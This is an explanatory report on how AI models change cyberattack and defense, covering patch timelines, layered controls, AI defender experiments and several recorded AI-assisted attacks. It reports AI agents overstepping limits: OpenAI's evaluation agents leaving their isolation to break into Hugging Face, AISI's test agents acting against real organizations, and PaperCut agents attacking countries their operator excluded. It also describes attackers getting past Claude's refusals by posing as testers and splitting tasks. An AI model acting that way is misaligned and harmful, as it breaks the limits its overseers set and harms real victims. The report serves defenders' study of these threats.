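Epoch spent about as much trying to attack Google Chrome and didn't succeed. This is some evidence that a well-defended program can withstand attacks by current open-weight models. Ament and colleagues don't consider it strong evidence, since better instructions or a better model might have worked.

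### Four days in September

Many companies use GitLab's software to store and manage their code. On Thursday, 10 September 2026, GitLab released a fix for a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw could let anyone without an account read any file on a GitLab server, according to *GitLab's critical flaw is already drawing internet-wide probes* (Otto, 2026). By Friday, the security firm watchTowr had seen attackers probing the internet for vulnerable servers. That afternoon, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

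Federal agencies then had three days to fix the flaw, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*. That made the deadline Monday, 14 September, although Muncaster (2026) gives it as the 15th in *Hackers Exploit Maximum Severity Flaw in GitLabs*. An agency could meet the deadline and still leave its server open over a weekend, for three days after the probing began.

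Nothing in these accounts shows that the attackers used AI. *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had also exploited another critical GitLab flaw soon after its disclosure in August. AI lets more people exploit flaws this quickly, and in more kinds of software.

The three-day limit comes from a directive that CISA issued on 10 June, partly because it expected AI to shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) tells civilian federal agencies to rank flaws by four questions:

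- Can people reach the affected machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Would it give the attacker partial or total control of the machine?

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and it must also check whether someone has already broken in. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA examined, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. The directive lets agencies postpone those less urgent fixes so that staff can move quickly on the most urgent ones.

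This is a sensible trade, but it depends on the urgent group staying small. If AI lets attackers exploit more flaws soon after they become public, more will enter the catalog and need a fix within days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The agencies' 180-day preparation period ends on 7 December. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services, set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules. The directive doesn't bind the hospital, though CISA encourages private organizations to follow it.

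### A flaw found on day 30

The GitLab timeline begins with the fix, but to see whether restraint gives defenders enough time, it helps to start when a closed model is released to selected defenders. Suppose they find a flaw 30 days later, the maintainers use all 90 days to fix it, and the finder waits another 45 days before publishing the details. Under AISI's estimate of four to seven months, the preparation window lasts roughly 122 to 213 days.

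| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Selected defenders get the closed model |
| 30 | They find the flaw |
| 120 | Maintainers release the fix |
| 122 | Open-weight models catch up, on the shorter estimate |
| 163 | An organization that takes 43 days finishes installing the fix |
| 165 | The finder publishes the details |
| 213 | Open-weight models catch up, on the longer estimate |

On the longer estimate of 213 days, the process ends 48 days before attackers can download a comparable model, but on the shorter estimate of 122 days, it ends 43 days after they can. The 90-day and 45-day periods total 135 days, so the process would take too long on the shorter estimate even if defenders found the flaw on the day of the release. On the longer estimate, they would have to find it by day 78.

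The danger may come earlier than either estimate suggests, because attackers can start from the fix on day 120 instead of waiting for the details on day 165. Exploiting a flaw after seeing its fix is also easier than discovering it, so a weaker model than the one that found the flaw may be enough. Opus 4.8 still built two exploits in Anthropic's Firefox tests, though that was far fewer than Mythos Preview built.

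Faster repairs would change the result considerably. If the maintainers took only the average two weeks, they would release the fix on day 44, and an organization that took 43 days to install it would finish on day 87. That is 35 days before even the shorter estimate, and no developer would have to restrain its model longer.

### Closing the patch gap

Browser makers have responded by releasing updates more often. Mozilla now releases the small updates between its main Firefox versions weekly instead of roughly monthly, and Chrome also updates weekly. This cuts the longest waits, but Epoch's experiment already took place on a nearly weekly schedule, with six Firefox versions in 40 days. A weekly update can still come several days too late to stop an attacker who needs between 12 and 48 hours.

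Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Attackers would then be unable to study a fix before users can install it. However, fewer people could review the change beforehand, and open-source projects rely on such review to catch mistakes. Secrecy also stops helping on release day, when attackers can compare the old and new versions. Ament and colleagues also advise against publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine.

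After a fix is released, the remaining delay depends on how it is installed. Firefox downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. When a service runs on the maker's own machines, the maker can install the fix before announcing it. GitLab's hosted service was already running the corrected code when the company announced its September fix, so only customers who ran GitLab on their own servers still had to update quickly.

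Automatic updating has its own risk, because a faulty update also spreads automatically. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. Many organizations therefore test an update on a few machines before installing it everywhere. This protects them from bad updates but gives attackers more time, so updating quickly becomes more important as exploits become easier to develop.

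AI can also help repair flaws. OSS Scanner includes proposed fixes in its reports, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes for 81 Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber had found. Checking a suggested fix may take much less time than writing one, but maintainers still have to check it, because a patch might stop the crash that revealed a flaw without correcting the underlying mistake, or it might break something else.

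Evidence is missing on how often AI-written patches are wrong. Anthropic reports more than 2,100 vulnerabilities patched in three weeks but gives no error rate. If, for illustration, 5% of those patches were faulty, about 105 flaws would still be open in software whose owners believed they had fixed them. Stenberg's experience with curl can't supply the missing rate because it concerns mistakes in finding flaws, not in repairing them.

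### Writing software with fewer flaws

Xiao and colleagues think that reducing the number of flaws would be a more lasting defense than patching them faster. One way is to write important software in a memory-safe language. In older languages such as C, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or write outside its assigned memory, and attackers can often use this to take control. Rust, a newer, memory-safe language, prevents most of these mistakes because its compiler rejects code that might contain them.

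Memory errors make up about two-thirds of the public vulnerability records on Anthropic's November dashboard. That share may overstate the problem, since a crash is easy for a model to recognize and confirm, but it suggests that memory-safe code would prevent many flaws. The other third includes logic mistakes, which programmers can make in any language, that let attackers bypass login checks or use forged certificates. The records also include a memory error in Firecracker, Amazon's program for running virtual machines. Firecracker is written in Rust, a memory-safe language, but programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks where they need to.

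Moving existing software to Rust is slow, and the new code can contain new mistakes. For old code, Xiao and colleagues also recommend protections in processors and operating systems that make whole types of exploit fail even when the flaw hasn't been fixed. These protections can't stop every attack, but they work against flaws nobody has found yet.

Mathematical proof can offer a stronger guarantee. In formal verification, a programmer states exactly what a program must or must never do and proves that the code complies. A separate program then checks every step of the proof. This has been too expensive for most software. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. AI models could lower the cost by writing the proofs, and the checking program would reject any faulty ones.

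Publishing a proof doesn't show attackers where to find a weakness, as publishing a patch can. But a proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove. If a proof showed that the hospital's program for opening medical images can't crash with a memory error on images below a set size, it wouldn't cover larger images, other kinds of error or the rest of the system. Even if all the hospital's software were perfectly verified, the hospital could still lose its records to someone with an administrator's password.

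### Machines that stay unpatched

GitLab's September fix covered three release lines, 19.1 to 19.3. According to *GitLab CVE-2026-85706* (Bissett, 2026), the flaw was also in six older lines, for which GitLab released no fix. The company had stopped supporting the newest of these, 19.0, three weeks earlier, and 19.1 was due to lose support on 17 September, a week after its fix came out. Customers on the older lines had to either take their servers off the public internet or upgrade to a newer line, which can take much longer than installing a patch.

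Operators of some equipment don't have even that choice. Xiao and colleagues warn that industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances will become more exposed as exploits become easier to develop. A factory may allow changes only during scheduled maintenance, and a power company may have promised its customers uninterrupted service. Many devices accept software only from their manufacturer, which may be slow to release an update or may have gone out of business. If the hospital's imaging scanner contains the flaw from the earlier example, the open-source maintainers could fix the flaw in a day, but the scanner might still be vulnerable a year later.

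AI can help defend equipment in factories and hospitals, and in October Anthropic started a program with 11 firms to bring Claude to defenders of industrial systems. But AI can't give a factory more maintenance days or make a manufacturer support a ten-year-old scanner. Until a hospital can replace that scanner, it has to assume the scanner is flawed and keep intruders from reaching it.

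## What do authentication, segmentation and detection add?

If the hospital can't patch its scanner, it can still limit who reaches it, what they can do from there and how long they go unnoticed. The same measures help against break-ins that involve no software flaw. In Verizon's data, phishing and stolen or misused credentials together accounted for almost as many break-ins as software vulnerabilities did.

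AI attackers can also break into systems without exploiting software flaws. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attack and defense. In just over four hours, it gained control of 11 of the 13 machines it had discovered. It used default and reused passwords and the simulated company's own administration tools, and exploited no software vulnerabilities.

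### Protecting the way in

Ordinary multi-factor authentication asks for a password and a code from a text message or an app. An attacker can get past it with a fake login page that passes whatever the victim types, including the code, straight to the real site. AI helps attackers write the messages that lead people to the page.

Phishing-resistant authentication closes this gap with cryptography. When the receptionist registers a hardware key, the key creates two matching numbers, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the key uses its private number to sign the challenge together with the web address the browser is visiting. The real site rejects a signature made on a fake page because it has the wrong address, and the receptionist has no code to give away, however persuasive the message was.

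Attackers can still get around the login. After a user logs in, the website stores a session cookie in the browser, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. Malware can copy that cookie, which lets the attacker use the account without a password or a key. Websites can limit this by ending sessions sooner or tying each session to one device. An attacker might also phone the help desk, claim to have lost the key and ask to register a new one. AI voice cloning makes that call more believable, so hospitals need a strict procedure for replacing keys.

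Taking a service off the public internet prevents strangers from attacking it directly, even with a zero-day. AI doesn't weaken this protection, though it can help attackers find a server that everyone at the hospital has forgotten. The hospital also has to keep some systems reachable from the internet, because staff need a gateway to log in from home and suppliers may need their own connections.

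### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions its owner needs, slows lateral movement as well as privilege escalation, but reusing administrative passwords across machines undoes much of this benefit. On a second, better protected range, the attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* made its biggest advance by cracking one administrative password that gave it access to six more machines. AI makes password reuse more damaging because a model can quickly try each password it finds on every machine it can reach.

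Segmentation limits which machines can connect to each other. The hospital could put its scanner behind a firewall that lets it send images to the archive and blocks all other connections. An intruder on the reception computer then can't reach the scanner, and an intruder on the scanner can reach only the archive. A model can't use persuasion to get a forbidden connection through a firewall, but it can keep testing every permitted one. Segmentation fails when someone adds a temporary exception and never removes it, or when an intruder takes over an administration tool that has to reach every section.

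*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two ranges with AI defenders in place. Opus 4.6 attacked each network ten times. On the first, where an intruder could move fairly freely, it took over 2 to 12 machines in every run. The second modeled a healthcare provider and a government agency, with firewalls between sections. There, the attacker took over no machines in nine runs and two in the tenth, after the defender's session had ended.

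The first network had default passwords on its firewalls and monitoring tools, while the second had strong ones, so the experiment can't support the researchers' conclusion that network layout alone decided the outcome. Many of the same researchers had earlier found that Opus 4.6 could take over the second network when nobody defended it, in about 48 hours over five sessions. Segmentation and strong passwords slowed the attacker more than tenfold but didn't stop it. Both studies come from a team led by Alias Robotics, which develops one of the defending models.

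### Noticing the intruder

Endpoint detection software runs on each computer and monitors its programs, files and connections for signs of an attack. Network detection monitors the traffic between computers, so it can cover a medical scanner that can't run extra software. Both can reveal an intruder at any step after the break-in, and sometimes during it. Logs let investigators work out afterwards what the intruder did, if the hospital keeps copies where the intruder can't delete them.

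Detecting an attack is much easier than blocking it. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes 20 automated attacks on an eight-machine network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. In the runs the researchers compared, Defender detected between 86% and 100% of the recorded events but blocked at most 15.4%, and usually less than 4%. The real blocking rate may be higher, since Defender doesn't report every block and the researchers switched off its cloud-based protection to keep conditions stable. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the automated attacker.

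Someone then has to pick out the important alerts. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security teams that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. In their own tests, a rule meant to catch password theft fired 55 times, mostly on normal Windows activity. A hospital with two security workers could therefore miss an intruder even with excellent detection software.

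Unusual outgoing traffic can be a clearer sign. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed strange data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. They investigated and found that some of the AI agents under test had been acting against real people and organizations.

AI makes detection harder in some ways. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that AI agents altered their attack code to get past the defenses on individual machines. But AI seems to be worse at avoiding detection than at attacking networks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded at 100% of short tasks in network attack but only 52% of those in evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%, so evasion barely improved between the two models. These are one company's tasks, but the results suggest that AI has weakened detection less than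 it has weakened the controls meant to keep attackers out.

Monitoring tools can also help an attacker. In one run reported in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defending agent changed every password on the company's main network but left the default password on the monitoring system. That system had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker logged in to it, read an administrator's new password and took over the network.

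### Decoys and backups

A decoy is a fake account, file or server that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Employees have no reason to use it, so it produces few false alarms. The hospital might leave a password for a nonexistent administrator on a reception computer, which can expose an intruder who is exploring the network. An AI agent that tries every password it finds could easily set off the alarm, though a more careful agent might recognize the trap. Decoys don't help if the intruder never comes across them or if nobody responds to the alarm.

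Backups matter at the last step of a ransomware attack. AI doesn't make a disconnected copy easier to encrypt. But a gang with an administrator's account can delete backups that are connected to the network, so at least one copy has to be offline. The hospital also has to practice restoring its systems, or it might discover during an attack that the copies are incomplete or take three weeks to load. Backups don't help if the gang threatens to publish stolen records.

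### Why three layers are weaker than they look

Suppose a hospital has three controls, each of which misses 30% of attempted attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, give the general formula. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the probabilities that each layer catches an attack, the chance that at least one does is

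1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃) …

In practice, layers of defense often fail together. Suppose that in 10% of attempts the attacker has an administrator's account that can switch off authentication, segmentation and detection. If each control still misses 30% of attempts overall, it must miss about 22% of the remaining attempts. Even if the controls fail independently in those remaining attempts, all three fail in about 11% of attempts overall, roughly four times the 2.7% expected if they always failed independently.

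In eight of the ten runs on the first network tested in *Synthetic APTs*, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the program defenders used to monitor and manage the machines, and sent its own commands through it. One weak password had compromised both the machines and a tool for protecting them. Separate administrators, passwords and suppliers make controls more independent, but also more expensive to run.

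AI models let attackers make far more attempts, which raises their chance of getting through at least once. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.7% chance of success on each attempt would have a 94% chance of at least one success in 100. The actual chance is probably lower, because real attempts tend to fail repeatedly for the same reason and each one gives defenders another chance to notice.

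Extra layers of detection also produce more false alarms. If three detectors each flag 5% of innocent activity and their mistakes are independent, together they flag about 14% of it.

### AI defenders against AI attackers

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team had an identical vulnerable machine to defend and 15 minutes to attack the other's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The matches produced 46 results, one for each team in each match.

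| Result | Share of 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attackers gained entry | 28.3% |
| Defenders patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defenders patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defenders did both and the attackers never got in | 15.2% |

The defenders' 54.3% was significantly higher than the attackers' 28.3% (p = 0.019), but neither of the stricter measures of defense differed significantly from the attackers' figure. Defenders often changed settings unrelated to the flaw and broke the service they were protecting.

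These results don't show that attack and defense are equally difficult. With so few matches, the strictest comparison is consistent with anything from a 4-point advantage for defense to a 30-point advantage for attack. The defenders also started with full administrative access to their machines, while the attackers got only an address and very little time. Success rates for patching one flaw and breaking into a machine are also hard to compare because the tasks are so different. The study is more useful as a warning about how people measure defense, because the defenders' success rate fell by more than half when they also had to keep the service working.

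The same problem affects some impressive results in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Besides the two large ranges, Opus 4.6 attacked two simpler networks for an hour at a time. The researchers counted the flags it captured, which are markers that prove an attacker reached a particular place.

| | No defender | One machine defended | All machines defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-machine network | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
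| 30-machine network | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine barely helped on the larger network, because the attacker used another machine with the same weakness. One central agent that could control every machine did as well as a separate agent on each, and it cost less than $3 per run with Opus 4.6 as the defender. But on the larger network, the defenders blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable, which in a hospital would cut doctors off from the patient records the defense was meant to protect.

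The tests on the two large ranges were more realistic. On the first, an Opus 4.6 defender tripled the time the attacker needed, from about 4 hours to 12, and reduced the number of machines the attacker took over from 11 to 6. On the segmented network, the defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48, and the attacker took over no machines. A smaller model also successfully defended the segmented network, mainly because that network was already well protected. But on the first network, although it detected the attacker sooner than Opus did, it never changed the important passwords and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took over 11 machines, the same number as with no defender.

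### A hardened network with nobody watching

Models tested on AISI's standard ranges face no active defenders or defensive software and are not penalized for setting off alarms. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by AISI on 1 December 2026, reports results from a much better protected network. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research, and AISI deliberately left no planned route through it.

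*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a company network defended by separating corporate, management and research systems, giving administrators a dedicated workstation, signing or encrypting internal traffic, and running endpoint protection automatically. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows machines.

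In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, about three times the headline's five, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the test network's design, urged organizations to reassess their risks.

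Several conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and technical problems forced it to disable a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines outside. This was a flaw in the test, though real networks contain similar mistakes. However, AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

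Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but the same model defeated Zero Energy. The two organizations tested different systems, so a hospital shouldn't assume a product is safe just because its supplier calls it hardened.

The most important thing Zero Energy lacked was a security team, human or AI, to investigate the endpoint software's alerts. The results therefore show that these preventive controls can fail against the newest models, but they don't show that the attacks would have succeeded on a monitored network. A median of 15.4 hours is long enough for a security team to intervene, if someone sees the right alert and has the authority to act.

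### Should software cut off an intruder automatically?

Intruders in real networks often leave much less time than that. ReliaQuest reports that intruders take 34 minutes on average to start spreading, while the AI defender needed 48 minutes to contain the attack on the segmented network. The comparison is rough, because ReliaQuest starts counting once the intruder is inside, and the AI defender's time includes scanning from outside. But a person who needs ten minutes to notice an alert, twenty to investigate and ten more to get permission would take 40 minutes, which is too slow for the average intruder even during office hours. Only an automatic response could be quick enough for the fastest intruder, who started spreading after four minutes.

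Automatic containment means software disconnects a computer or suspends an account without waiting for a person. Prinos and Brush found that it made at least 85% of the recorded blocks in six of their eight trials. In some early trials, after alerts had built up from previous attacks, it stopped the attacker so thoroughly that the researchers got almost no data and had to start clearing old alerts between tests.

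Defender's automatic system was also unpredictable. In two tests of the same network with the same settings, two days apart, it recorded 111 blocking events and then 991. It contained essentially one user account but not others the attacker was using, including an administrator's. A hospital that relied on it might not know which accounts it would stop.

False alarms are the main argument against automatic containment. Disconnecting a computer because of an ordinary software update is a nuisance in an office but could be dangerous in an operating room. An attacker might also trigger containment deliberately, for example by making doctors' accounts look compromised so that the hospital locks them out. And an attacker who takes over the containment tool, as happened with Velociraptor, can use it against every machine it protects.

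Aljumaily and colleagues modeled what happens when people review alerts before anyone acts. As review rose from 12% of alerts to all of them, the chance that the system acted on innocent activity fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. The chance that it acted on a real attack also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because they assumed that reviewers wrongly dismiss one real alert in ten. The inputs are illustrative, and they also assumed that automatic action always works, so a hospital can't use the results to decide how much to automate. The model also leaves out the delay that review causes, and avoiding that delay is the strongest reason to automate.

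Whether software should disconnect a machine without approval depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The hospital could let software disconnect a reception computer immediately, since the receptionist can use another one, but require a person's approval before it disconnects the records server or a scanner in use. It could also make automatic blocks expire unless someone confirms them, and keep a separate emergency account in case the software locks out the administrators. Someone still has to be on call overnight to approve the blocks that software can't safely make alone.

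## Which defenses held in recorded AI-assisted attacks?

Investigators of a real attack have to use whatever the attacker and the victim left behind to work out which controls were running and when the attack began, whereas researchers already know this in a simulated network. Six cases between September 2025 and October 2026 are documented well enough to compare, although nobody has shown that the attackers in the last one used AI.

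### Claude and the espionage campaign, September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

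The group's operators chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

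Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic had several chances to intervene. Claude's refusal training failed because the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and each small task looked harmless by itself. Monitoring did better, but it detected the attack only after it had gone on for some time. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims.

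The bans stopped the group from using those accounts but couldn't remove the group from networks it had already entered. In one intrusion, Claude had created a hidden account in the victim's system. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. The victims had to find and remove the intruders themselves.

It isn't clear why most of the 30 targets escaped. Some may have had better defenses, and the bans may have interrupted attacks on others. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic doesn't say how many targets escaped for each reason.

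Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from a report by Anthropic, which had mixed motives for publishing it. In the report, Anthropic admits that attackers fooled its model, but also advertises the model's capabilities and argues that defenders need it.

### FortiGate firewalls, January and February 2026

A series of break-ins to FortiGate firewalls provides the best evidence for hardening, because investigators could read the attacker's own notes. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 of these firewalls, which many organizations also use for remote access, in over 55 countries. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attacker probably wanted money and had low to medium skills.

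The attacker used commercial AI services from at least two companies to plan attacks, write tools and suggest commands. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. A provider could in principle have noticed this request, though a professional security tester might ask for the same help. AWS does not report any refusal or ban that interrupted the campaign, which lasted more than five weeks.

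The break-ins were simple. The attacker searched the internet for firewalls whose management pages were open to anyone and tried commonly reused passwords. A correct password was enough because these devices didn't require a second factor. AWS saw no use of flaws in the FortiGate software. The stolen configuration files revealed more passwords and the layout of the network behind each firewall.

At several organizations, the attacker then took over Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions on most Windows networks. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting files.

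The attacker usually failed against better-protected systems and moved on to easier targets. According to the notes, services had been patched, ports the attack needed were closed, and some exploits didn't work on the victim's operating system. At one organization the attacker had already broken into, the notes describe the most important systems as "well-protected". The models could produce accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't repair an exploit that failed or adapt when the network differed from the plan.

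This is unusually direct evidence, since the attacker had no reason to overstate the victims' defenses. But when the attacker moves on, only the organization left behind is protected, and the total number of victims may stay the same if there are plenty of easier targets. The attacker was also using early-2026 models. An attacker with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardened but unmonitored network in every run, would have less trouble adapting.

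Amazon sells cloud security, and its advice to victims includes several of its own products. But its main recommendations, such as closing management pages and requiring multi-factor authentication, apply regardless of which products an organization buys.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face and got in. Unlike in the other cases, the developer was also the operator, so there was no malicious customer for account bans and identity checks to stop.

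The relevant restraint was the test's isolation. Developers often switch off safeguards to measure a model's hacking ability, which is reasonable only if the model can't reach anyone else's systems. OpenAI's agents reached a real company, so whatever barriers surrounded the evaluation failed.

Hugging Face's defenses didn't keep the agents out either, but the company used its logs to reconstruct the attack. It had to use an open-weight model for this because commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests.

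Both companies had an interest in how the public understood the incident. OpenAI was responsible for the agents, and Hugging Face's business depends on sharing open models, one of which had just proved useful. Forlini contrasted Hugging Face's detailed technical report with seven bullet points from OpenAI.

### PaperCut print servers, August 2026

PaperCut makes software for managing printing, and many of its customers are schools. On 27 August 2026 it disclosed two serious flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and it released emergency patches. On 31 August another attacker, probably Russian-speaking, used AI to develop exploits for both flaws, according to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*. GreyNoise, a security company, runs decoy servers across the internet to study attackers.

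The attacker first practiced on a private copy of PaperCut connected to a small Windows network. Once the exploits worked there, hundreds of AI agents used them on real organizations. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to breaking into a real victim in under four hours. The agents compromised at least 440 servers at 395 organizations in 48 countries. They breached 11 of those organizations within 26 seconds.

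OpenAI's safeguards had little chance to take effect. The agents used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, only as the program that gives a model its tools and tasks. The model itself came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its main models, so the attacker could have run a private copy that nobody monitored.

Even the attacker had trouble restraining the agents. The attacker had ruled out 28 countries as targets, mainly former Soviet states, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Russia and Kazakhstan.

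The victims had at most four days to patch the flaws in their internet-facing servers, and had not done so. PaperCut ran on Windows with the highest level of privilege by default, so an intruder who got into the program controlled the whole server. Most of these servers were also connected to Active Directory, which gave the intruder a route to the rest of the network.

The agents were much less successful after the initial break-in. They collected login details from 280 victims but gained administrator control of the whole network at only 12 organizations, about 3% of the total. The fastest of these takeovers took five minutes, and one at an American high school took seven.

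Some of the other 383 organizations probably had strong administrative passwords or good segmentation, but those defenses may not be why the attacks went no further. The agents may have made mistakes, or the attacker may have wanted only a way in. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to use the access or pass it to other criminals, and a criminal who sells access can leave the rest of the attack to the buyer.

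Researchers at the security company Hunt.io later found some of the attacker's files on a publicly accessible server. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* (2026) reports that 45 targets still had working tunnels into their networks when the researchers copied the files. Patching closes the original hole but not a tunnel the intruder has already built, so organizations that patched late also had to search for intruders.

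GreyNoise, which sells lists of addresses to block, had been tracking the attacker's main internet address since early July because of earlier attacks on other products. A customer who had blocked that address might have avoided some of the August attacks. Hunt.io, which also sells security services, advises organizations to look for the intruder's behavior instead of relying on blocked addresses alone. This advice is likely to stay useful longer than a list of addresses, because an attacker can quickly rent a new one.

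### Storm-0940 and Microsoft 365, September and October 2026

In the next campaign, the attacker reached its victims through a supplier they trusted, ConnectWise, which makes software that IT contractors use to manage their clients' systems. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the ConnectWise compromise to a group it calls Storm-0940. According to Microsoft, the group used an AI tool called ARTEX to speed up the attack and abused application credentials across Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service.

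ARTEX directs an AI model through a simulated attack, from studying the target to taking data, with little human help. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) describes it as an open-source tool. ARTEX can work with any AI model, so finding it doesn't show whether the attacker used a closed model, whose developer might have noticed, or a private copy of an open-weight one.

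Storm-0940 usually gets in by exploiting internet-facing programs or by password spraying, trying a few common passwords on a large number of accounts. Neither method is new, and Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) had already described the group's use of passwords obtained this way. With ARTEX, the group often gained privileged access to an organization's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it as a target, according to Coker's *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants* (2026).

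At ConnectWise, the group took control of the identities of several cloud applications. These applications use their own credentials to log in to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts and do jobs such as making backups. The customer has already approved the application, so the login looks normal. No employee is involved in the login, so even giving every employee a hardware key wouldn't block it.

The most widely repeated number, more than 2,250, is how many tenants (organizations' separate areas within Microsoft 365) the group tried to sign in to, as Coker makes clear. IntelFusions wrote that the group used ARTEX to "reach" them. At 2,900 attempts a minute, the group could have tried every tenant once in under a minute. Microsoft found evidence of further activity in "multiple" customers' systems, including new credentials and changes to privileged roles, but that doesn't mean the group broke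 into all 2,250.

ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and discovered the misuse of its application identities on 17 October. It then took several services offline, including Cloud Backup. The shutdown blocked the group's access through those applications, but customers lost the services for days, and ConnectWise only began restoring Cloud Backup on 22 October. The shutdown couldn't undo changes the group had already made in customers' accounts, so ConnectWise told customers to look for them. The company said existing backups were isolated and encrypted, with no sign of tampering.

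Microsoft can see sign-ins across its whole service, so it is well placed to measure the attack. It also sells products that protect Microsoft 365, and describing attacks as too fast for people to handle helps sell those products. ConnectWise also has a reason to stress that a state-backed attacker using AI was responsible.

ARTEX soon appeared in other attacks. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that the criminal group Storm-3358 began using it against financial organizations in October. By 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used it. Microsoft says the groups used it to speed up work they were already doing, such as studying networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications.

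### PHP2Shell, October 2026

In the PHP2Shell case, the known users of AI were security researchers at two companies, Calif and Wiz. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that they used the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and to build exploits for them. A 2024 audit had already found one of the flaws, but PHP's developers left it unfixed, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

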